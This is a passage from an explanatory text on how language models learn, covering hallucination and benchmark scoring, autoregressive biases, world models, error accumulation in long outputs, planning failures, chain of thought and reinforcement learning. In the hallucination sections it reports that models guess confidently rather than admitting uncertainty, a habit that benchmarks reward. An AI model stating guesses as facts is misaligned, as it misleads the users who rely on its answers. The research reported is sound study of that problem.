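Guessing a date also gives a lower loss than saying the date is unknown. In the training text, a date follows "Mia Holdner was born on", even if the model has no way to predict it. Spreading the probability evenly over 365 dates gives a loss of 5.90 nats. Moving half of that probability to "a date I don't know" would raise the loss to 6.59 nats.

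Kalai and colleagues use an idea from Alan Turing to estimate how many facts a model is missing, based on the facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If someone records 100 birds and 20 of them belong to species seen only once, the next bird has roughly a 20% chance of being a new species. Similarly, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. With 100 million training examples and no calibration gap, the exact theorem puts the minimum error rate at about 18%, with 99% confidence.

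This version assumes that the facts follow no pattern and that users ask about people as often as the training text mentions them. Birthdays fit the first assumption well. Unlike birthdays, national capitals appear many times in training text, so models rarely get them wrong. Miao and Kearns (2025) followed up the theory with an empirical study of one-off facts, calibration and hallucination.

The proof applies to any model that learns a probability distribution over texts, including one that generates a whole document at once. Kalai and colleagues compare predicting one token at a time to the way people speak one word at a time. The limitation comes from fitting a distribution with incomplete information, so calling a model a "next-token predictor" explains it poorly.

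Errors can also come from a model's design. Kalai and colleagues give the example of an old kind of language model that predicts each word from only the previous two. It makes the same prediction after "completely out of" whether the sentence began with "she" or "he", so it can't reliably choose between "her mind" and "his mind". If both cases are equally common and those are the only possible answers, the model is wrong at least half the time. Transformers can use the earlier pronoun, so a better design can fix this error, unlike an error about a birthday that isn't in the training data.

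### Why false statements survive post-training

A language model can avoid hallucinating despite the lower limit. For example, a program that answers a fixed list of questions correctly and otherwise says "I don't know" never hallucinates. It avoids errors by giving "I don't know" far more probability than the training text does, which makes its calibration gap large. Post-training can move a chatbot toward this behavior. According to OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, GPT-5 hallucinated significantly less than earlier models, especially when reasoning, but it still hallucinated.

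Kalai and colleagues blame the remaining errors partly on how developers measure progress. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine give a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". On these benchmarks, a model with a 20% chance of being right gains 0.2 points on average by guessing instead of saying "I don't know". Developers who choose models by these scores will tend to choose models that guess.

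*Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposes subtracting points for wrong answers and stating the penalty in the question. If a correct answer earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0, a penalty of t / (1 − t) makes answering worthwhile only above a confidence of t. For a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 3 points. A model with 60% confidence would then lose an average of 0.6 points by answering, while one with 80% confidence would gain 0.2.

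The Nature version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), added an experiment in which Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 answered 4,326 short factual questions. When the instructions set out scoring equivalent to a penalty of 3 or 9 points for each wrong answer, all four models had negative scores, so they would have done better by never answering.

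The researchers also tried a simple safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. Under ordinary scoring, the safeguard reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, so a developer looking only at accuracy would have rejected it. Under the stated penalties, it improved every model's score.

The experiment shows that these models were overconfident even when told the penalty for an error, and that ordinary scoring can penalize a useful safeguard. It doesn't show how much of their overconfidence came from developers trying to raise benchmark scores. This explanation of what happens after base training is less certain than the proof about base models. Some of the four models have since been replaced, so the results don't cover the newest ones.

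### Improbable answers

Next-token prediction can also affect performance on tasks with one definite answer. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted that language models would do better when the correct answer is a likely piece of text, even if its likelihood has nothing to do with the task. ("Autoregression" means predicting each token from the ones before it.) They also expected models to do better on common tasks than on equally difficult rare ones.

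They tested GPT-4 on simple puzzles:

| Task | Easier case | Accuracy | Harder case | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a simple cipher | Likely sentence as answer | 51% | Unlikely word sequence as answer | 13% |
| Reverse a list of words | Likely sentence as answer | 97% | Unlikely word sequence as answer | 53% |
| Translate into Pig Latin | Most common variant | 42% | Rare variant | 23% |

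A shift cipher replaces each letter with the letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. A shift of 13 is over 100 times more common in internet text than a shift of 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from the 13-place cipher, but it decoded the 12-place version as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) traces the prediction to a Bayesian analysis, which combines the evidence for each answer with how common that answer is. Suppose a model's attempt at decoding favours the correct sentence over another by 5 to 1, but the other sentence is 100 times as common in text. The combined odds for the correct sentence are 5 to 100, so the model will probably choose the wrong one. If the decoding favoured the correct sentence by 10,000 to 1, the combined odds would be 100 to 1 in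 its favour. On this account, an answer's low probability causes errors mainly when the model's own calculation is unreliable.

Reasoning models should therefore show a smaller effect, since they work through a problem before answering. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated several of the tests on o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model. The model did about as well on the rare variants as on the common ones, but its accuracy at decoding ciphers ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely.

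Some differences reappeared on harder problems. When every word in a list began with "i", o1-preview was better at sorting the list alphabetically than in reverse. It also generated far more tokens when forming acronyms from the second letters of words than from the first letters, though its accuracy was nearly the same (99.9% and 100%).

In *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) removed the evidence from the cipher task by giving small Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 models random strings of letters and asking which shift had produced them. No shift was more plausible than any other, yet each model consistently favoured some.

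The GPT-4 and o1-preview scores are out of date, because current models reason better and can often run code. A few lines of Python can decode any shift cipher, however unlikely the message, and McCoy and colleagues suggested code as a possible remedy in 2024. The newer experiment shows that small models still have the underlying bias toward likely outputs. It is an open question how much of that bias remains in the strongest reasoning models when they work without code.

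### Accurate orbits without the law of gravity

Sutskever's argument implies that a model that predicts the planets' motion well enough will have learned what moves them. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* with a 109-million-parameter transformer trained on 10 million simulated sequences of planets orbiting a sun. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and trained with cross-entropy, so predicting a planet's next position was a classification task.

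The program's predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions in solar systems that weren't in its training data. When it predicted a hundred steps ahead, its squared error was about a thousandth of the squared error from assuming the planet stayed still.

Vafa and colleagues then trained the network further to predict the force on each planet. By Newton's law, this force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. After training on 1% of the true forces in our solar system, the network predicted the rest poorly.

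On a larger set of simulated systems, the researchers used a program to search for a formula that matched the network's force predictions. They ran the search on five samples and got five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One contained only a mass and no distance. When they gave a simple method the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered Newton's law every time.

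A possible objection is that a small planet's mass barely affects its orbit, so the network could predict the orbit without learning the mass. Vafa and colleagues partly dealt with this by including two known forces from each test system in the further training. They also trained another network on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, and it did no better. The objection still limits the argument. Johannes Kepler could describe the planets' orbits accurately before Isaac Newton explained them. Similarly, training a network to predict positions favours learning whatever helps with positions, which may not include everything needed to calculate forces.

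In the same research, Vafa and colleagues found a similar result for Othello, a board game in which players place and flip discs. A transformer trained on lists of moves chose a legal next move 99.9% of the time. When the researchers trained sequence models further to reconstruct the board, the models often got some squares wrong, but the incorrect board frequently allowed the same legal moves as the real one. This fits the earlier results on soft labels, since contexts with the same possible next tokens tend to get similar feature vectors.

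Learning to predict moves still helped with other tasks. After further training to identify which player had more discs, the pretrained transformer was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one trained from random parameters. So the pretrained network had learned a good deal about the board, even if not a complete and reusable model of it.

Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three general reasoning models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Each model received 450 positions of a planet and the size of the force at ten of them, and had to fill in the rest. The models were not told that the numbers were forces. Most of the results were poor. The models had learned from large amounts of text about physics, so they probably failed to recognize that Newton's law applied. The test covered five solar systems and used models from 2025, so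 it is weak evidence about the stronger models available now.

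## From predicting one token to writing a sequence

An image classifier is finished once it outputs a label, but when a language model writes, each token it produces becomes part of its next input. The training loss measures how well the model predicts the next token after text that somebody else wrote. When the model writes, it has to continue its own text, including any mistakes.

### Teacher forcing and autoregressive generation

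Suppose a network is learning from "The ferry leaves the island at noon". After "The ferry leaves the", it gives "harbour" a probability of 0.6 and "island" 0.1. The training step makes "island" a little more probable. The context for the next prediction is "The ferry leaves the island", even though the network favoured "harbour". Training on the true preceding tokens instead of the network's own predictions is called *teacher forcing*.

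When the finished model writes, there is no original to return to. This is *autoregressive generation*, in which the model's own tokens become the context. If the program picks "harbour", every later prediction has to follow from "harbour":

| Word to predict | Context in training | Context in generation |
|---|---|---|
| 5th | The ferry leaves the | The ferry leaves the |
| 6th | The ferry leaves the island | The ferry leaves the harbour |
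| 7th | The ferry leaves the island at | The ferry leaves the harbour for |

Teacher forcing makes training fast because every context is available in advance, so the program can process a whole text in one pass. Generation needs a new pass for each token.

An image classifier can be part of a similar loop. If a network sorts road images into "steer left", "steer right" and "go straight", and its outputs steer a car, one bad turn can put the car on the verge, and the next image will show the road from there. A network trained only on recordings of good drivers may have had no images like that in its training data. Similarly, a language model's training data may contain few examples of the kinds of mistakes it makes. Researchers call this mismatch between training inputs and the inputs a model gets in use *exposure bias*. It comes from using a model's predictions to produce its next input,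 which people do with nearly every language model but few image classifiers.

### Whether errors must accumulate

The best-known argument that this loop is fatal comes from Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a set of lecture slides, used e for the probability that any one token takes the text outside the set of correct answers. The probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is then:

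P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

With an error rate of 1% per token, a 100-token answer is correct with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%. The probability falls to 13% for 200 tokens and 0.004% for 1,000. LeCun concluded that autoregressive language models are "doomed" and that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

The arithmetic is correct, so the dispute is about the assumptions. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, lists three:

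- The error rate is the same at every position.
- Errors are independent of one another.
- The model cannot recover from an error.

LeCun stated the independence assumption in his slides for a September 2025 seminar, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*. But a version of the formula holds without it. If eₖ is the chance of an error at token k, given that every earlier token was right, the probability that an n-token answer is correct is exactly (1 − e₁) × (1 − e₂) × … × (1 − eₙ). The argument then depends on whether these chances stay near 1% throughout a long answer.

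LeCun's e includes only errors after which no correct answer is possible. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) derives a bound in which errors do accumulate, but it also treats a step as harmful only once the text has committed to a meaning from which the target can't be recovered. If a model writes "7 × 8 = 54" and then corrects itself with "no, 56", the error doesn't count, as long as the reader accepts a corrected answer. So a model could make errors in 1% of its tokens and still have an e much lower than 1%.

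Miranda proposes testing whether LeCun's formula or a model that allows recovery fits real systems better, but reports no results. In the recovery model, suppose a text on track has a 1% chance of going off track at each step, and a text off track has a 20% chance of returning. As the text gets longer, the share of steps it spends on track settles at 0.20 / (0.01 + 0.20), or about 95%.

Another objection is that tokens differ in difficulty. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that a few key tokens account for most of the risk of error, while grammar and context make the rest nearly certain. Suppose a text of 1,000 tokens has 20 key tokens with an error rate of 1%, and the others have an error rate of 0.001%. The chance that the text has no errors is 0.99^20 × 0.99999^980, or about 81%.

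Uneven error rates aren't enough by themselves, though. If each of the 1,000 tokens had the average error rate, the chance of no error would still be 81%. For longer texts, that chance depends on how the number of key tokens grows. In a text of 10,000 tokens, it is 12% with 200 key tokens and 61% with 40. A long proof may need a new idea on every page, so the objection is stronger for some kinds of text than for others.

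### Measuring errors over long tasks

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, used LeCun's assumptions to calculate how many steps a model can complete with a given chance of success:

number of steps = log(chance of success) / log(accuracy per step)

A model that is 99% accurate at each step has about a 50% chance of completing 69 steps without an error. At 99.9% accuracy, it has the same chance of completing 693 steps. The formula that seems to rule out long answers therefore also implies that a small gain in per-step accuracy makes much longer tasks possible.

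They then tested whether accuracy per step is constant. They gave models a list of common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. At every turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. But the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models in this test, which has 32 billion parameters, made at least one mistake within 15 turns more than half the time when it had to answer directly.

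Accuracy fell as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote earlier answers in the conversation so that a chosen share of them were wrong. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Larger models were more accurate after long histories that were entirely correct, but not after histories full of errors. Earlier errors therefore make later ones more likely, so the problem is worse than LeCun's formula implies, because the formula assumes that errors are independent.

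Next-token prediction offers a natural explanation, since a text with many wrong sums is likely to continue with another. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) describes this effect with a simple formula:

failure rate at step t = q × (1 + c)^(t − 1)

Here q is the failure rate after correct steps, and c is how strongly earlier errors affect later ones. If q is 0.1% and c is 0.02, the failure rate reaches 0.7% by step 100. The formula is an illustration that nobody has fitted to a real model.

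By contrast, the accuracy of the Qwen3 reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before each answer, stayed the same at turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two reasons. Reinforcement learning may have made the models less likely to continue a pattern, and their earlier reasoning was no longer in the context. Removing old turns from the history also helped models that didn't reason.

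In another test, models had to add up as many numbers as they could in a single turn while staying at least 80% accurate. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If GPT-5's error rate was constant, it made about one uncorrected error in 10,000 steps. These models date from 2025, and newer ones often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. A constant error rate of 1% per token can't be right for these models.

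Models don't always correct their mistakes well. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, cites a comparison in which GPT-3.5 solved 66% of problems at first and corrected 26.8% of its errors without outside help. The strongest model solved 94% at first but corrected 16.7% of its errors. One proposed explanation is that a strong model's remaining errors are deeper and harder for it to detect.

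Outside checks can help more. Suppose a program can reliably check whether each block of 100 tokens is correct, and the model rewrites any block that isn't. At LeCun's 1% error rate, a block takes 2.7 attempts on average, so the model writes about 27 blocks to produce a correct text of 1,000 tokens. If the program could check only the whole text, the model would need about 23,000 attempts at the full text. Checking each block makes the amount of writing grow in proportion to the text's length, although few kinds of writing can be checked this reliably.

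In the conversation *Learning Abstractions*, LeCun and Manyika (2026) discuss systems in which a language model produces many candidate answers and a second network picks the best. LeCun calls these "no longer pure LLMs" and says that a pure one does no search. On that definition, the argument applies to a single unchecked run of a model and does not cover some current systems.

### When quality need not fall with length

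Theorists study this problem under the name *imitation learning*, in which a learner copies an expert from recordings. In older results, the total damage over H steps can grow with H², because a learner that makes a mistake at one step may do badly at all the steps that follow.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved that training with the log loss, which is the cross-entropy loss of next-token prediction, can avoid this growth. In the simplest case, the expert always makes the same choice in the same situation, and one of the models that training can choose from matches the expert exactly. With probability at least 1 − δ:

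expert's score − model's score ≤ 8 × R × log(2 × M / δ) / n

R is the highest possible score for a whole sequence, M is the number of models to choose from, and n is the number of recorded sequences. Suppose an answer scores 1 if correct and 0 if not, there are a million possible models, and the learner sees 10,000 sequences. With δ at 0.01, the model's accuracy is at most 1.5 percentage points below the expert's. The formula doesn't include the length of the answers, so this limit is the same for 100 tokens as for 100,000.

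The proof compares the expert and the model as they write from the same prompt. Their contexts are identical until they first choose different tokens, so the model can't encounter an unfamiliar context before departing from the expert. The chance of at least one departure is the same whether measured along the expert's text or the model's. The model can lose at most R by departing, however badly the rest goes, so it is enough to keep the chance of any departure small. Log loss does this because the token losses add up to a loss on the whole sequence.

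This is consistent with LeCun's formula. A 1% chance of at least one error in 100 tokens means an error rate of about 0.01% per token, while the same chance in 10,000 tokens means about 0.0001%. Foster and colleagues' theorem shows that training can lower the error rate per token as sequences get longer, partly because longer sequences contain more labels to learn from.

The guarantee requires that the number of models to choose from not grow quickly with length, which is plausible for a transformer because it uses the same parameters at every position. If every step can earn a point, the maximum score R grows with length, and so does the limit. When the expert makes varied choices, as human writers do, the gap generally shrinks with the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as much data. The gap still doesn't depend on length if the maximum score is fixed.

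Foster and colleagues tested the prediction by training networks to imitate a simulated walking robot and a player of the Atari game *BeamRider*. The results stayed the same or improved slightly as the tasks got longer. Their small experiments with text showed mostly the same pattern, though less clearly.

### When the right model is not available

The most demanding condition is that some available model matches the expert exactly. No network of limited size reproduces the distribution of all human text. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, examined what happens without this condition. They measured how far a model is from the truth with the squared Hellinger distance, D², which compares the probabilities of whole sequences and is zero only if they all match. The guarantee they looked for has this form:

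D²(trained model) ≤ C × D²(best available model) + an error that vanishes with more data

If C is 1, training eventually finds a model as good as the best available one. With log loss, C can grow in proportion to the length H.

Suppose one text in 1,000 is in a language that model A handles badly, giving each correct token a hundredth of the probability it should have. Model A is perfect on everything else, so its average loss is above the entropy floor by log(100) / 1,000, or 0.0046 nats per token. Model B is slightly wrong everywhere, and its average loss is 0.0040 nats per token above the floor. B is therefore better by the training objective. Over 1,000 tokens, however, B's small errors add up to 4 nats, so its texts differ noticeably from real ones, while A still writes perfectly 999 times out of 1,000.

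Rohatgi and colleagues also proved that no method that adds up separate losses for each token can always avoid a factor that grows with H. Their proof uses models that, unlike transformers, have separate parameters for each position. It also relies on a case in which the best model's error is only 2^−H. For 20 tokens, that is about one in a million, and 20 times as much is still negligible. The theorem rules out a general guarantee, but it doesn't show that language models lose much quality.

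Comparing models on whole sequences instead keeps C constant but takes too much computation to be practical. Rohatgi and colleagues proved that for a simplified class of language models, no efficient method can keep C from growing substantially with sequence length. Their proof assumes that *learning parity with noise* is hard, which they describe as a standard assumption in cryptography. In that problem, each example is a string of bits labelled by whether the bits at certain hidden positions include an odd number of ones. The learner has to find those positions even though some labels are wrong.

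### A path that teacher forcing hides

LeCun assumes that training has produced a fairly accurate predictor. Bachmann and Nagarajan designed a task in which teacher forcing fails to produce one. The model receives a star-shaped map, with several arms leading out from a central point, and has to write the path from the centre to a goal at the end of one arm.

Suppose a star has two arms, 7 → 3 → 12 → 5 and 7 → 9 → 4 → 8. The model sees the six links in random order, along with the start, 7, and the goal, 8. The correct answer is 7, 9, 4, 8. Working backward from the goal makes this easy, because only 4 leads to 8, only 9 leads to 4 and only 7 leads to 9.

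Teacher forcing gives the network an easier way to predict most of the answer. When the network has to predict 4, its context already contains the correct 9, so it only needs to find the link that starts at 9. It can predict 8 from 4 in the same way. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the "Clever Hans cheat", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its trainer's reactions. The network can't predict the 9 this way, because two links start at 7.

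Once the network has learned the trick, it can learn to trace the path back from the goal only from one token in each answer. That token provides little guidance, since a procedure that gets three of four steps right usually does no better than a guess. Bachmann and Nagarajan proved that if partly correct procedures get no credit, learning time grows exponentially with the number of steps. With 10 possible operations at each of four steps, there are 10,000 procedures to try.

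The experiments matched this account. On stars with d arms, the models chose the right path about 1/d of the time, no better than picking an arm at random, even though they had learned 200,000 training examples perfectly and the test maps had the same shape. The failure appeared in transformers, including a pretrained version of GPT-2, and in Mamba, which has a different architecture. When the researchers put a random first step into the answer, the models nearly always followed that arm to its end, even if it led away from the goal.

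When trained to write the path backwards, even models that started from random parameters learned the task, because each step then needed only one link. In another version of the training, the network couldn't see the correct answer so far and had to predict the whole path from the map. This worked on some of the easier stars, but on most the networks couldn't fit even the training examples.

An ordinary image classifier can't have this problem, because the label of one photograph is never part of the input for the next. Here the loss and the update are the same as for photographs, but the order of the labels determines whether the network learns to search.

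### How general the failure is

Bachmann and Nagarajan suspected, but didn't test, that the problem extends to tasks such as writing stories, where an author may have to choose the ending before the beginning. Frydenlund (2025) disputes this in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, having found that small changes make the star task learnable with ordinary teacher forcing.

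One change that worked was replacing some of the earlier answer tokens with blanks or random numbers during training. Another was picking goals partway along an arm, so that some examples needed only one or two steps back. Training on arms of different lengths also worked, as did training on branching trees and testing on stars.

Frydenlund argues that all these changes help the network learn the search in smaller pieces. Some of the changes leave the Clever Hans trick available, so the trick can't be the whole explanation. In another test, the networks first had to list which starting point belonged to which end point. They could name the starting points but usually couldn't connect them to the end points. This suggests that tracing an arm is harder than choosing between arms.

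The networks were small, and none of the methods worked reliably on larger stars. Only 3 of 20 training runs succeeded when the goals were partway along the arm and the other settings were Bachmann and Nagarajan's originals. Frydenlund has therefore shown that teacher forcing can teach this kind of search, but not that it does so reliably.

Other researchers changed the data or the objective. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) kept teacher forcing but added hints about later points on the path to the training text. A model trained this way could solve the task on star graphs with two arms and paths of length 10 by first writing a hint for itself. *The Factorization Curse* (2024) solved the task reliably by hiding random parts of the text and training the network to fill them in, which removes the fixed left-to-right order.

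Ordinary text is more like Frydenlund's varied training sets than like the original star graphs. It contains short and long versions of the same problem, summaries that give the ending first, and proofs that state their conclusion before the argument. This variety may be why language models learn some planning, such as preparing a rhyme, despite teacher forcing, but it doesn't guarantee that they learn to plan wherever planning would be useful.

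### Computing through intermediate steps

Feeding each token back into the model lets errors build up, but it also gives the model more computation. LeCun objects in one of his slides that a language model performs a constant number of steps between input and output. This is true of a single token, since the text passes through a fixed number of layers. But if the model writes 500 tokens of working before its answer, it has run 500 times, and later runs can use the earlier results.

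A very simple predictor that outputs 1 if the weighted sum of its inputs is above a threshold, and 0 otherwise, can't compute whether exactly one of two bits is 1. Suppose the weights are u and v and the threshold is t. For the output to be 0 when both bits are 0, t must be at least 0. For the output to be 1 when only one bit is 1, u and v must each be greater than t. Their sum is then also greater than t, so the predictor wrongly outputs 1 when both bits are 1.

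The same kind of predictor can do it if it writes one extra token first:

1. Write c = 1 if a + b > 1.5, and otherwise 0.
2. Write the answer, which is 1 if a + b − 2c > 0.5, and otherwise 0.

If both bits are 1, then c is 1 and the second total is 0, which gives the right answer. Repeating the calculation gives the *parity* of a longer list, which is 1 if the list contains an odd number of ones:

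| Bit read | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity so far | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A transformer is far more powerful than this predictor and can in principle compute parity in one pass, but Frydenlund notes that parity is extremely difficult for transformers to learn.

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2024) compares transformers that answer at once with transformers that write intermediate steps. One of the harder problems is tracking five cups through a long series of arbitrary shuffles. If the complexity classes TC⁰ and NC¹ are different, as most computer scientists believe, a transformer of fixed depth can't do this in a single pass for every number of shuffles. It can if it writes one step per shuffle. If the number of steps may grow as any fixed power of the input length, transformers can solve every problem that an ordinary computer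 can solve in polynomial time.

Intermediate steps also make learning easier. Suppose the answer is the parity of a hidden subset of the input's 20 bits. There are about a million possible subsets, and a guess that is wrong by a single bit predicts no better than a coin toss. Algebra can find the subset from clean examples, but gradient descent has almost no signal to follow toward it. If the training text also gives the parity after each bit, the learner can check the bits one at a time, because the running parity changes at a 1 only if that bit is in the subset.

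*Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* (Malach, 2023) proved a general version of this. Even simple linear next-token predictors can learn to approximate any function that a computer can calculate efficiently, if the training data contain suitable intermediate steps. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi and colleagues, 2025) showed that the number of training examples needn't grow with the number of steps. The reason, as in Foster and colleagues' theorem, is that the model applies the same rule at every step.

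These theorems assume that someone has written the steps down, and published text often omits them. Writing out the steps still helps a lot in practice. In Sinha and colleagues' addition task, the language model DeepSeek-V3 failed at four additions when it had to answer at once, while its reasoning version, R1, managed more than 100.

### Models that do not predict one token at a time

If the abilities of language models came from classifying one token at a time, models trained in other ways should lack them. Researchers have changed different parts of the method:

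| Method | What the network predicts | Classifies tokens? | Writes left to right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token prediction | The next token | Yes | Yes |
| Multi-token prediction | Several coming tokens | Yes | Yes |
| Masked diffusion | Hidden tokens anywhere in the text | Yes | No |
| Continuous vectors | A list of numbers standing for several tokens | No | Yes |

*Multi-token prediction* makes the smallest change. At each position, the network also predicts tokens further ahead, so it can't rely only on clues about the next one. *Learning with Foresight* (2026) describes DeepSeek-V3 as a prominent example, pretrained with both multi-token and ordinary next-token prediction. The paper also cites research in which multi-token prediction outperformed next-token prediction at several model sizes.

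However, *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) found that several objectives of this kind made next-token predictions considerably worse. It instead proposes training the network to predict its own next internal state as well as the next token. Networks trained this way solved close to 100% of the star tasks at every size tested. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) cautions that better answers don't prove that a network has learned the underlying rules, because predicting further ahead can also produce shortcuts.

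Masked diffusion models don't predict tokens in left-to-right order. The training program hides a random share of the tokens, and the network predicts them from the visible ones. To write an answer, the network starts with every token hidden and fills them in over several rounds. Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, trained a model with 8 billion parameters this way. It performed about as well as Meta's Llama 3 model of the same size on a range of tests, and it could learn from examples in its context and follow instructions. These abilities therefore don't require generating text from left to right. But masked diffusion still uses softmax and cross-entropy over a list of tokens, so this result doesn't show whether they require classification.

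*Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (Shao et al., 2025) provides that test. The researchers first trained a network to compress a few tokens into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and to recover the tokens from it with over 99.9% accuracy. They then trained a second network to predict the next vector. A vector can take infinitely many values, so there are no classes for softmax to assign probabilities to, and the researchers had to use a different loss. Their models performed as well as ordinary language models that needed considerably more computation. This shows that a network can learn to write text without classifying tokens, as long as it learns what is likely to come next. It doesn't show that every ability would survive the change in models as large as those behind leading chatbots, because the models tested were much smaller.

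## Reinforcement learning after pretraining

The chatbots people use have all been through post-training, so pretraining is only part of how they were made. Instruction tuning uses the same loss as pretraining, and its labels are still the next tokens in a text. Reinforcement learning has no text to take labels from, so it relies on scores for the model's own responses.

### The two updates side by side

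The classification step shifts the parameters in the direction that makes the label more probable:

change in parameters = step size × gradient of log P(token in the text)

Reinforcement learning for language models mostly uses a *policy gradient*:

change in parameters = step size × weight × gradient of log P(token the model chose)

In both formulas, P is the token's probability given the tokens before it. The simplest method, REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, uses the reward for the response as the weight.

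*What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) explains why this raises the average reward, which is the sum, over all possible responses, of each response's probability times its reward. There are too many possible responses to compute this sum directly. But the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so the program can estimate the gradient of the average reward by sampling a few responses, multiplying the gradient of each one's log probability by its reward, and averaging the results.

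Suppose a model has three possible answers to "What is 7 × 8?". It gives "54" a probability of 0.665, "56" 0.245 and "63" 0.090. If a training text contains the answer "56", the classification step changes the three scores in proportion to (−0.665, 0.755, −0.090). In reinforcement learning, the model draws "56" only 24.5% of the time. It then earns a reward of 1, and the step is the same. After any other answer the reward is 0 and nothing changes. The average step is:

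0.245 × (−0.665, 0.755, −0.090) = (−0.163, 0.185, −0.022)

The average step with a reward has the same direction as the step with a label, but is about a quarter as large. If the model found the right answer once in a million attempts, the average step would be about a millionth as large. Unlike a label, a reward can't teach a network an answer to which it assigns almost no probability until the network has produced that answer.

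### Training only on successes

In *rejection sampling*, the model answers each question several times, and the program discards the wrong answers and trains the model on the rest. Averaging over only the correct answers removes the factor of 0.245, so the step in the example becomes identical to the classification step with "56" as the label. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, notes that rejection sampling uses the same loss as instruction tuning, and *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) derives that loss as a cross-entropy. The method is therefore classification, with the model's own correct outputs as the training text. Davis and Recht note that a developer could also train an ordinary classifier this way, by sampling classes until one matched the recorded label, though this would waste a lot of computation.

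Many current methods also train the model on its wrong answers. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO, in which the model answers a question several times. Each answer's weight is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight answers are correct, each correct one gets a weight of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. The negative weight directly lowers the probability of the tokens in a wrong answer, whereas pretraining lowers probabilities only indirectly.

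In the basic version of GRPO, every token in a response gets the same weight, so when a correct solution includes unnecessary steps, training reinforces those too. *DeepSeekMath* reports that scoring each reasoning step separately worked better.

Davis and Recht showed that, for rewards of 0 or 1, these methods all increase some function of the probability of a correct answer. REINFORCE increases the probability itself, rejection sampling increases roughly its logarithm, and GRPO increases roughly the arcsine of its square root. They compare choosing between such methods to choosing between two standard classification losses.

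| | Pretraining | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the step | Changes the log-probability of a token after its context | The same |
| Source of the token | Existing text | The model |
| What counts as correct | The token that came next | A response that scores well |
| Best possible result | Matches the proportions in the text | Always earns the highest reward |

The last row has a side effect. Suppose a model solves a problem by method A in 30% of attempts and by method B in 10%, and fails in the other 60%. If each outcome has one score, a REINFORCE step changes the score, on average, in proportion to the outcome's probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward of 0.4:

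- Method A: 0.3 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.18
- Method B: 0.1 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.06
- Failure: 0.6 × (0 − 0.4) = −0.24

Both methods are correct, but A gains three times as much. With further training, B can become rarer than it was at the start. Next-token prediction would have kept both methods in proportion to their share of the text.

### AlphaGo's two stages of training

AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go, combined classification and reinforcement learning years before chatbots did. Its developers began with a 13-layer convolutional network much like an image classifier (Silver, Huang et al., 2016, *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*). The input was the board, treated as a 19 × 19 image, and the label was the move a strong human player had made. After training on 28.4 million positions, the network correctly predicted 57.0% of the moves in positions it had not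 seen, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier result.

They then copied the network and had the copy play against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. The update had the same form as before, except that it multiplied the gradient for each move by +1 if the player won the game and by −1 if it lost. Training ran for 10,000 batches of 128 games.

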